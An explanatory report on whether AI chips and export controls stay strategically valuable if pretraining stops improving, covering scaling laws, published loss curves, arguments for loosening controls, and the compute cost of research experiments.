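# Research experiments and automated AI research as reasons AI chips stay valuable after a pretraining plateau

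## What chips are used for and what a pretraining plateau would mean

AI chips are processors that do the arithmetic of machine learning in bulk. Most of them are graphics processing units, or GPUs, and the American company Nvidia designs the most widely used ones. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, on the view that a country with fewer chips will make slower progress in AI. For several years that view had a simple basis. Companies improved their models mainly by making pretraining runs larger, and larger runs need more chips. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text and other data.)

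From late 2024, a number of observers argued that larger pretraining runs had stopped producing worthwhile gains. There are two arguments against the idea that such a pretraining plateau would make a country's chip shortage much less harmful. First, better training methods come out of large numbers of experiments, which also run on chips. Second, AI systems now do part of the research, so a company with more chips has, in effect, more researchers.

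### Chips, FLOP and export controls

"Compute" means processing power, whether measured in chips, chip-hours or arithmetic operations. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Nvidia's H100, the main chip in AI data centres in 2023 and 2024, performs up to about 10^15 FLOP a second at the precision usual in training, and real training runs achieve perhaps 40 per cent of that. At this rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. The AI news site Transformer estimates that a run ten times larger would take an ordinary laptop 30 million years.

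The US Commerce Department issued the first broad controls on chip exports to China on 7 October 2022. They require a licence to export chips above certain performance thresholds, and they also cover the machines for making such chips. The department's stated aim was to keep China from using advanced chips for weapons, military planning and surveillance. A few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had described a wider goal. He said the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in such technologies, whereas it had previously aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. The government has since tightened and loosened the thresholds several times, and a rule of November 2026 extends licensing to data centres abroad that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. This report uses "compute denial" to mean the whole effort to keep a rival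 from buying or renting advanced AI chips.

Governments restrict chips because chips are easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. Only a few companies can make them, while methods spread through papers, published models and people who change jobs. How much the restrictions slow a rival therefore depends on how much AI progress relies on compute and what that compute is used for.

### Where the compute goes

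An AI company spends compute in four ways. The most visible is the final training run, which produces the model the company releases. This run starts with pretraining and continues with post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions, write code and reason through problems. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the high-scoring ones.

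Researchers run experiments before a final training run. They train small models to compare designs or mixtures of data, repeat the promising comparisons at larger sizes, and train some models that the company never releases. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic quoted in Transformer, said that a company wants to be sure it has the right algorithm before it commits a large amount of compute to a run.

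The other two uses are both inference, which means running a trained model to produce output. Inference for customers earns the revenue. A company also runs models for its own research, as agents that propose experiments, write the code for them and interpret the results. That use hardly existed a few years ago. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the share of research that AI performs and the allocation of compute among the three things the public should be able to track.

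Spending figures often combine final training runs and experiments under research and development. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI's spending on research and development compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. The final run of GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model of that period, probably cost between $200 million and $500 million, a small part of that total.

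The boundaries between these uses are sometimes unclear. Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, since the model has to generate answers to learn from. A large model may also write training text for a smaller one, and that compute could be counted toward either model's training. Companies also deliberately use more compute for one purpose to save it on another. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) points out that frontier models train on up to 100 times more data than would be efficient if training were the only cost, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. The same chips can also do all four jobs reasonably well, so a company that lost access to a tenth of its chips would cut its least valuable work rather than shrink every activity by a tenth.

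### Scaling laws and diminishing returns

The case for larger runs rests on a regularity in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". It does the same for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the test text. The loss, which many writers call log-perplexity, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of zero.

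For a fixed training method, loss falls with compute along a smooth curve, known as a scaling law:

L(C) = E + aC^(-b)

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, because text is never fully predictable. Researchers estimate the positive constants a and b from actual training runs. Suppose, for illustration, that E is 1.7, b is 0.15, and a is chosen so that the second term is 0.3 at 10^24 FLOP.

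| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Gain from the last tenfold step |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2.000 | |
| 10^25 | 1.912 | 0.088 |
| 10^26 | 1.850 | 0.062 |
| 10^27 | 1.806 | 0.044 |

Each tenfold step multiplies the removable part of the loss by 10^(-0.15), or about 0.71. The last step in the table uses a hundred times as much extra compute as the first and lowers the loss half as much. The slope of the curve is -abC^(-b-1), so with ten times the compute, one more FLOP lowers the loss about 1/14 as much.

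Diminishing returns were part of the scaling law from the beginning. Companies kept scaling anyway because small drops in loss came with large gains in what models could do. A flattening loss curve alone is therefore not evidence of a plateau.

The formula can also include algorithmic progress. If a better method makes each FLOP as effective as m FLOP were before, the law becomes L = E + a(mC)^(-b). With m equal to 10, a run of 10^25 FLOP reaches the loss that used to take 10^26. Better methods and more chips both lower the loss by raising mC, so a chart of loss against time doesn't by itself show how much each contributed.

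### Three meanings of "plateau"

People use "plateau" to mean different things. The first is that pretraining runs stop growing because companies lack the money, electricity or chips for larger ones. The scaling law may still hold in this case, but nobody is training larger models. Josh You, an analyst at the research group Epoch AI, told Transformer that a model 100 times larger every two years would require a company to expand its computing capacity tenfold each year, which You considers unrealistic. This kind of plateau may mean that there are too few chips, and it is not evidence that they have lost their value.

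A plateau can also mean that runs keep growing but each unit of compute adds less capability than the old trend would suggest. The loss might be getting close to E, or further drops in loss might no longer produce useful skills. The usual example from 2025 was Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Its pretraining was the most data-heavy of any model up to then, yet Transformer reported that assessments did not put it much ahead of smaller models such as GPT-5. But some observers suspected that xAI had used brute force to try to compensate for lacking its competitors' algorithmic improvements. If so, Grok 4 is weak evidence of what a large run with the best methods would have achieved.

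Finally, useful data may run out. The Chinchilla scaling law, which researchers at DeepMind fitted in 2022, splits the removable loss into two parts:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens. If D cannot grow, extra compute can only go into a larger N, and the loss never gets below E + B/D^β however many chips a company adds. Training on the same text repeatedly helps, but less with each pass.

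Patel and Han tried to measure how much pretraining progress has depended on data. They combined the publicly known model recipe of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public text collections of each year, and trained the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP. On ten fairly easy benchmarks, the improvement in data over those years reduced the compute needed for the same performance 12-fold, and the improvement in models reduced it 3.7-fold. They argue that the main driver of pretraining progress will stall if AI-written text cannot extend the supply of data, though they have no particular reason to think this is happening. Even their largest runs were ten million times smaller than a run of 10^26 FLOP. They suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have room to absorb mediocre text, and that the main benefit of better model designs was to make very large runs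 possible.

### Where the plateau claim came from

In late 2024, headlines announced that scaling was dead, and the leading AI companies reportedly no longer saw enough return on larger pretraining runs. GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025, seemed to confirm this. You believes that OpenAI found it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. OpenAI had raised training compute about a hundredfold with each earlier whole-numbered generation, but GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less than GPT-4.5.

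Epoch AI attributed the reversal to new post-training methods, developed around September 2024, that produced "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer. Until 2024 most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. With the new methods, a company could get the same performance from roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training would perform as well as one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the old post-training. Applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments than OpenAI had the time or chips for, so it applied them to a smaller model.

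Chips were in short supply overall. You estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them, and probably more. Such a run would have tied up about half the company's chips for three months, when it also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. You did not expect a pretraining run of that size before 2027. So this was a plateau in the first sense, and most people who studied it at the time expected it to end.

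### What the loss data of late 2026 show

Outsiders could mostly only guess at pretraining progress until 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's internal measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The post covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on text from OpenAI's own code that they had not seen in training. Pachocki wanted AI companies to use loss as a common measure for slowing development, with each company pausing at agreed levels until it can understand and monitor its models well enough.

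GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives loss figures for later models alongside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
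|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | unknown |

GPT-4 assigned the correct next token a probability of about 40 per cent on average (a geometric mean), and GPT-6.2 Astra assigns it about 47 per cent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR two days after OpenAI's post, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster.

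The factor of seven is uncertain. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi (2026), reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI admits that its test set is small, and it changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can distort comparisons across that gap. METR itself gives a range of about four to ten times, according to 机器之心, and found no similar acceleration in the capability index. METR researchers have since suggested that models differ in how well they turn longer output into better answers, which might explain the mismatch, but this is only a hypothesis so far, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

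gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, explains the steep part of the line differently, arguing that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved its problems around March 2026, and then quickly applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing capacity. If so, the steep part is partly catching up, and it would be rash to extend it far into the future, but loss still fell. This account also helps explain the earlier, flat part of the line. thezvi notes how little pretraining changed at OpenAI between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The people who declared a plateau in 2024 and 2025 had noticed a real stall in OpenAI's pretraining, even if they were wrong to take it for a limit.

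Anthropic's figures show the same trend, though less dramatically. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December in response to OpenAI, gives Anthropic's loss curve. Anthropic uses different test data and units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. Its loss fell by 0.034 in almost two years, from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. It later fell by 0.025 in seven months, from 0.250 in April 2026 to 0.225 by November. The November figure comes from an unreleased model, so the comparison somewhat overstates the recent speedup.

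Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Outside estimates put GPT-4, a far weaker model from early 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so most of the 2026 models used less than about five times its training compute. Kaplan says algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities, which in the scaling law means that m rose much more than C.

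backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes post-training, which makes it more striking. Vladimir Nesov replies there that Anthropic's largest models may well be exceptions that lie above the line. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and that the run Anthropic plans to start in January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10^27. If these guesses are roughly right, the largest training runs are still growing, and the 10^27 FLOP run that You expected for 2027 is about to happen.

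### A conditional question

Pretraining loss has not plateaued. It is falling faster than it did two years ago at both companies that have published their numbers. Whether chips would keep their value after a plateau is therefore a hypothetical question.

The question is still worth asking because data might run out after all, or companies might stop on purpose. Pachocki's proposal amounts to an agreed plateau in loss, and Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Kaplan expects that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards smaller pretrained models with more reinforcement learning.

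OpenAI's years of flat pretraining loss give some idea of what would follow a plateau. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores range from 127 to 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports an industry-wide acceleration in the capability index that roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, while OpenAI's pretraining was barely improving.

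*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, by Ivanov, estimates how fast models would improve without gains in pretraining, using open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with equal pretraining loss, capability scores rose 52 per cent as fast as they did at the frontier of open-weight reasoning models, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. Taken at face value, this means progress would be about half as fast if pretraining loss stopped falling. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models. The estimate also comes from a period when post-training was growing from a very small base, and in 2025 Epoch AI thought post-training could not keep growing at that rate for much more than a year.

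Experiments matter most when progress comes without much larger training runs, because researchers have to find methods that replace scale. Despite Anthropic's modest training runs, Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, according to a summary by 机器之心, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use large amounts of it.

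## The case that a plateau makes denying chips less useful

Many people have drawn the opposite conclusion, that a country without the best chips loses less if larger pretraining runs stop yielding worthwhile gains. The technology blog Interconnected argued this in November 2024, when the first reports of a slowdown appeared. In its view, export controls had kept Chinese AI one to two years behind American AI, largely because advanced chips give the greatest advantage in pretraining. The "chokehold" would therefore weaken about as fast as the returns to scale diminished. The blog did not expect the controls to fail overnight, and it considered an imminent limit to scaling unlikely.

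About a year later the argument became part of the dispute over US policy. In December 2025 President Trump announced that the government would license exports to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip, though well below Nvidia's best. Jake Sullivan, by then out of office, said the United States was handing away its advantage. The next month Sullivan and Tal Feldman wrote that much depends on whether AI accelerates towards superintelligence (AI that substantially surpasses humans in all cognitive tasks) or plateaus for a long time. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) answered that progress had plateaued and that looser controls were therefore reasonable. It cites Chris Miller, who wrote a history of the chip industry, as saying that the government imposed the controls in 2022 because of concern about scaling laws. If so,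 a plateau removes the reason for the controls, while American companies still lose sales to Chinese chipmakers in the world's largest chip market.

The commentary appeared on 26 February 2026, the same month in which METR's analysis later put the start of the steep fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss. But the commentary's reasoning could still hold for a future plateau.

### What a tenfold larger run buys

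The core of the case is an argument about marginal value:

1. A chip matters in the competition between countries because it lets its owner train a better model.
2. After a plateau, a training run ten times larger produces only a slightly better model.
3. Export controls cost a rival the larger run.
4. The rival therefore ends up with only a slightly worse model.

The most formal version comes from three researchers at MIT, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. A "meek" model is one whose developer has a small, fixed budget. They use a published estimate of the scaling law:

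L(C) = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(-0.155)

Suppose that export controls always leave a rival with a tenth of the leader's training compute. The formula then gives these losses:

| Leader's run (FLOP) | Rival's run (FLOP) | Leader's loss | Rival's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 10^24 | 1.843 | 1.904 | 0.061 |
| 10^26 | 10^25 | 1.800 | 1.843 | 0.043 |
| 10^27 | 10^26 | 1.770 | 1.800 | 0.030 |
| 10^28 | 10^27 | 1.749 | 1.770 | 0.021 |

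The rival uses a tenth of the leader's compute in every row, but the gap in loss shrinks by 30 per cent from one row to the next. In the last row, the leader uses 9 × 10^27 FLOP more than the rival, and its model gives the correct next token about 2 per cent more probability than the rival's.

The argument is stronger if useful data have run out, because extra chips then bring both countries closer to the same floor. It fails if runs have stopped growing only because companies can't get enough chips, because a tenfold larger run would then still be well worth having, making premise 2 false.

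Gundlach and his co-authors also model how the gap changes over time. Two developers start with $1,000 each, enough for about 10^20 FLOP. Every year, better hardware gives both of them 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, and better algorithms make each FLOP 2.8 times as effective. The leader also multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year, while the other developer's budget stays at $1,000. The gap in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. It falls to 0.09 after ten years, when the leader is spending more than $300 million on a run, and to 0.03 after fifteen. If the leader's spending stops growing after five years, the gap hardly changes. They conclude that restricting compute may not be enough to keep frontier capabilities from spreading, and they name US export controls on GPUs among the policies that need rethinking.

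Their evidence from actual models is mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, the best cheap models had come close to the best models at any price by 2025. But when they used the number of parameters as a rough substitute for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing.

The same growth rates let us express a shortage of chips as a delay. Improvements in hardware and algorithms together make a fixed budget 3.9 times as effective each year, so a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget needs about 1.7 years to match the leader's current model. This delay is the same whether the loss curve is steep or flat, but a plateau reduces how much the leader's model improves in that time.

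### When a small gap in loss still matters

A small difference in loss does not necessarily mean a small difference in usefulness. A year later, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), from the same MIT group, proved in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that the gap between a leading and a meek developer always closes eventually on a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of test questions a model answers correctly. The gap can persist forever if the measure has no limit.

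Under the scaling law, a rival with about a ninetieth of the leader's compute would train a model that makes roughly twice as many errors per step, however large both runs become. Early on, the leader's model might fail on 0.5 per cent of steps and the rival's on 1 per cent. On a task with 100 steps that must all succeed, the leader's model would then succeed 61 per cent of the time and the rival's 37 per cent. Much later, when the error rates have fallen to 0.01 and 0.02 per cent, the success rates on the same task would be 99 and 98 per cent, and few users would notice the difference. But the leader's model could still handle tasks twice as long at any given success rate. At a success rate of 50 per cent, it would manage about 6,900 steps and the rival's about 3,500.

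For capabilities of the first kind, Fogelson and colleagues say, export controls delay a rival but don't hold it back permanently. In chess, for example, any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so a larger computer is of no further use to someone who only wants to beat humans. Some dangerous capabilities, such as automating a phishing campaign, may work the same way, with much of the harm becoming possible once a model is good enough. Where longer tasks or a lead over an active opponent have value, controls can preserve an advantage even though the loss curve is nearly flat. The marginal argument therefore holds only if the loss curve is flat and people care mainly about tasks on which good enough is sufficient.

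### Enough chips for one company

Even if a country does need runs as large as the leader's, it may not need as many chips as the leader has. Barath Harithas's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, distinguishes a country's total supply of chips from the number it can gather for one company. Harithas estimated that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million. But the largest American training runs at the time used about 100,000 GPUs, which is about 2 per cent of the Chinese total. A cluster of 500,000 would be 11 per cent.

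Harithas compares this to nuclear deterrence, which doesn't require matching the other side's warhead count. China could reach a critical mass by directing its chips to a single leading lab. Its chips are weaker on average, so a Chinese cluster would need more of them for the same run. About 1.9 million of the chips were to come from Huawei, and most of the others were Nvidia models with reduced performance for the Chinese market.

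The condition is simple to write down. Let N be the rival's total number of chips, s the share it can concentrate in one place, and T the number that a leading run requires. Export controls keep the rival from matching that run only if

sN < T

Harithas expects the controls to work in the long run because T has been rising fast. GPT-4 took about 25,000 GPUs, and a frontier model in 2030 might take millions, which China could not collect through smuggling and improvised substitutes. A plateau would undercut this expectation because T would stop rising while N kept growing through domestic production, smuggling and whatever sales the United States allowed. The modest size of most of Anthropic's 2026 training runs suggests that T may already be low for a good model, perhaps below 30,000 H100s.

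This argument counts against moderate restrictions, but very strict ones could still work if they pushed N low enough. With T at 100,000 and s at 10 per cent, China would need to have fewer than a million chips, less than a quarter of Harithas's estimate.

### Adapting to scarcity

A rival can also reduce its need for chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that US policy treats chips as a permanent chokepoint even though a growing share of progress comes from more efficient algorithms, better model designs and cheaper inference. Its main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released a competitive model priced far below American ones. Chatham House attributes this to better memory management and synthetic data, and calls such adaptation a rational response to the market. It accepts that export controls limit Chinese companies' compute.

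Chinese companies have reason to use less compute because, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, they can't buy the best American chips, domestic chips are weaker and hard to get, and they have far less capital than their American competitors. Harithas expects China to look for more fundamental ways to reduce compute use too. Today's models need so much compute partly because their basic design, the transformer, developed around the GPUs that were available. A different design might need much less.

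Better methods and more chips lower a model's loss in the same way, so a rival with a tenth of the leader's chips can offset the shortage with a tenfold gain in efficiency. At the MIT group's figure of 2.8 times a year, that takes about 2.2 years. After a plateau, the rival wouldn't need to offset the whole shortage, because even a partial gain would bring its loss very close to the leader's.

Some critics go further and say that export controls backfire because scarcity forces Chinese companies to innovate and makes them stronger competitors, an argument that RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) describes in order to dispute. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes a related reaction to R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. If a little-known company could approach OpenAI's o1 at a fraction of the compute cost, the argument went, then perhaps nobody needed huge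 numbers of advanced chips to compete at the frontier. The backfire claim is hard to establish, because nobody knows how efficient DeepSeek would have become with plenty of chips. But opponents of the controls only need to show that companies can adapt at a tolerable cost.

### Rules based on the size of a run

Like export controls, many AI rules depend on training compute. They apply to models trained above a compute threshold, which is 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 in the United States. These thresholds are based on the assumption that new capabilities come mainly from larger pretraining runs. If capabilities come from post-training or better algorithms instead, powerful models can fall below the thresholds, and countries with few chips can build them. Gundlach and his co-authors think governments would then have to monitor far more systems, or regulate data, algorithms and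 research breakthroughs instead.

Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026 made this worry concrete. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said a threshold of 10^26 FLOP can miss capable models. Anthropic had described that number as a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's frontier AI law, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25. By the MIT group's estimate of algorithmic progress, the lower threshold would offset about 2.2 years of improvement. After that, developers could match what a 10^26 run achieves today with 10^25 FLOP, or about 2,900 H100s for 100 days, which many more organisations can afford.

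The same problem affects proposals for international agreements. backslashN points to one called Plan A, whose designers thought it would be safe to publish algorithmic advances because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need fairly little compute, some clusters capable of exploiting these advances may be so small that no one is monitoring them.

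### The shared premise

All these arguments assume that compute matters mainly through the size of the largest training run. The marginal argument is about what a chip adds to that run, the critical-mass argument is about how many chips the run needs, and regulators set their thresholds by its size. The arguments also assume that algorithmic progress doesn't depend on compute. In the MIT group's model, algorithms improve at the same rate for everyone, regardless of how many chips anyone has. Fogelson and colleagues do consider what happens if leading companies keep their discoveries secret. They find that secrecy slows the meek developers down, but that these developers still catch up eventually on measures with an upper limit, provided that some progress continues to reach the whole field.

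If the premise were true, a plateau would greatly weaken the case for export controls. Once a country had enough chips for one leading training run, more chips would let it serve more customers but wouldn't make its best model much better. The United States could then sell China more chips with little strategic harm, and it would gain more from protecting its algorithms and trained models. Chatham House's proposal to also control who can use advanced models and on what scale would become more attractive. Interconnected expects that competition would move to applications, where it thinks Chinese companies may have a small advantage.

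A commentary in The Wire China points out that a shortage of compute also restricts experimentation, and so limits the discovery of the better algorithms that are supposed to make up for the shortage. The argument that a plateau makes denying chips less useful leaves this out when it implies that a company whose largest training run was already big enough would have little reason to buy more chips for research.

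## The case that experiments keep chips valuable

Researchers can rarely tell in advance whether a change to a training method will improve a large model, so they have to train models with and without the change and compare them. For this reason, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) predicts that restrictions on compute will slow algorithmic progress too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, adds that compute is in turn of little use without good ideas to test.

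If this is right, a company would want more chips for research even if its training runs had stopped growing.

### How a lab tests an idea

To test an idea for a better model design, a researcher first trains two small models, a baseline and one that is identical except for the new design, and checks which has the lower loss. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* quotes Ted Moskovitz, who leads Anthropic's Science of Scaling team, on how difficult controlled experiments are when so many variables change at once. For example, a new design may work best with a different learning rate, which sets how far the model's parameters move at each training step. A fair comparison then needs several runs of each version at different learning rates.

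Luck also affects the result. Training starts from random parameters and goes through the data in random order, so two runs of the same method end at slightly different losses. Researchers therefore repeat the comparison with different random seeds (the numbers that determine these random choices) and average the results. Halving the random error in the average takes four times as many runs.

An improvement in small models may not carry over to large ones, so the next step is a series of runs of rising size. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this step in unusual detail. Beam is an open-weight model that uses about 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters for any one token. Before training it, Reflection AI tested every proposed change on a "ladder" of smaller models, with about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters. It first fitted a scaling law to the baseline.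 For each change, it then calculated how much compute the baseline would have needed to reach the same loss, and divided that by the compute the changed model had used. In the notation of the scaling law above, this compute efficiency is

CE = (1/C) × ((L − E)/a)^(−1/b)

On the illustrative curve from the first section, a baseline run of 10^22 FLOP ends at a loss of 2.299. If a new design reaches 2.290 with the same compute, the baseline would need 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP to match it, so the new design is about 10 per cent more efficient. Reflection AI found that it couldn't distinguish changes of less than 5 per cent from noise. On this curve, 5 per cent is a difference in loss of about 0.004, so repeating runs helps researchers tell a real improvement from noise.

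Researchers then extend the trend to the size of the final run. If the gain is 12 per cent in the smallest models, 8 per cent in the next and 4 per cent in the largest, it may well disappear before the final run, while a steady or growing gain is worth keeping. Such extrapolation can go wrong. *ArchSpace* (2026) compared scaling-law predictions with actual runs of models with a billion parameters. For one of two designs, the predicted losses were about 1 per cent too high on average. The actual runs used about 130 tokens per parameter, far more than the 10 or so in the longest test runs at that size. On the illustrative curve, a 1 per cent error in loss is equivalent to an error of about 30 per cent in compute. The error cancels out of the comparison if it is the same for the baseline and the new design, but it may not be. The recipe with the lowest loss also didn't have the best benchmark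 score, so researchers have to test skills as well as loss.

A company also needs to know whether changes that work separately work together. From time to time Reflection AI combined many of its proposals in one trial run at the next size up, and if the result matched the projection, that run became the new baseline. The last trials before a final run, which some companies call "derisking runs", can take a lot of compute. If training tokens grow in proportion to active parameters, compute grows with the square of the active parameter count, so a trial with 6 billion active parameters would use about a fifteenth as much compute as Beam's final pretraining run.

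Reflection AI tested mixtures of training data on the same ladder. The final run would repeat some of its data. For example, it would go through its code 2.3 times on average, whereas a small model's short run would go through it only once. A mixture that repeats a small amount of excellent text many times would then look better in the test than in the final run. Reflection AI therefore gave the small models proportionally less data, so that they repeated it as often as Beam would.

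Reinforcement learning needs its own experiments. Researchers start several runs from the same pretrained model, give each a different set of tasks or a different rule for scoring answers, and compare the resulting models on new tasks.

### What a testing programme costs

Suppose a company tests 20 ideas, each with three seeds at four sizes.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Number of runs | Total (FLOP) | Share of the total |
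|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 60 | 6 × 10^21 | 0.1% |
| 10^21 | 60 | 6 × 10^22 | 0.9% |
| 10^22 | 60 | 6 × 10^23 | 9% |
| 10^23 | 60 | 6 × 10^24 | 90% |

The programme takes about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or 7 per cent of a final run of 10^26. With 200 ideas it takes 6.7 × 10^25, two thirds of the final run. The larger programme would occupy 29,000 H100s for 67 days, not counting baselines or learning-rate tuning.

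The compute needed depends less on how many ideas a company starts with than on how many it tests at the largest size. If the company starts with 200 ideas and keeps only about a quarter of them at each step (50, then 12, then 3), the programme takes 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about a forty-fifth as much. How many ideas a company can drop early depends on how reliable small runs are. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) argues that, with careful tuning, scaling laws hold even for tiny models, so researchers can choose the best method at that size and then scale it up. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) used models with 14 and 30 million parameters to predict the losses of models with up to 600 million, with a typical error of about 8 per cent. This is useful for planning a run, but an error that large could easily hide a difference between two good methods. Reflection AI learned little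 from models with fewer than 500 million active parameters, and some methods only show their benefit in large runs.

The full programme may still use little compute relative to what it yields. A method that makes pretraining 5 per cent more efficient is worth 5 × 10^24 FLOP on a run of 10^26. The 20-idea programme recoups its compute in a single run if two of the ideas bring 5 per cent each and the gains multiply. The 200-idea version needs 11 such successes. Later runs also benefit from the better methods.

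### What companies spend on experiments

Companies rarely disclose what their experiments cost, so Epoch AI estimated the figure for OpenAI in 2024 by subtraction. Press reports put OpenAI's training compute that year at $3 billion and its research compute at $1 billion, but the research figure was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and counted $2 billion, which brought research and development (R&D) to about $5 billion. It estimated that the final training runs for models OpenAI released or announced from spring 2024 to spring 2025 cost roughly $500 million, a tenth of the total.

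The largest item was GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed that the run took 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, which gives a cost of $130 million to $1.2 billion. Even the highest figure is less than a quarter of the R&D total. The total is less certain, because it comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024 and includes a projection for the last quarter. Outsiders also don't know how the company separates training from research. If the accounts spread research compute over three years, for example, R&D compute would be $6 billion and the share of final runs about 8 per cent.

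In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) extended the estimate to two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
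| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Denain and Wu started from estimates of the FLOP behind each released model and allowed about three months between training and release. They converted FLOP into dollars by assuming that chips ran at 15 to 35 per cent of their peak speed in pretraining, and more slowly in reinforcement learning. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a single video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share would be about 12 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval of 6 to 24 per cent. That figure is somewhat too low, because the total still includes the money spent developing Hailuo. Z.ai's total leaves out hardware the company owns, so its share may be slightly too high. A company that copies others should need fewer experiments, which fits MiniMax's figure but not Z.ai's.

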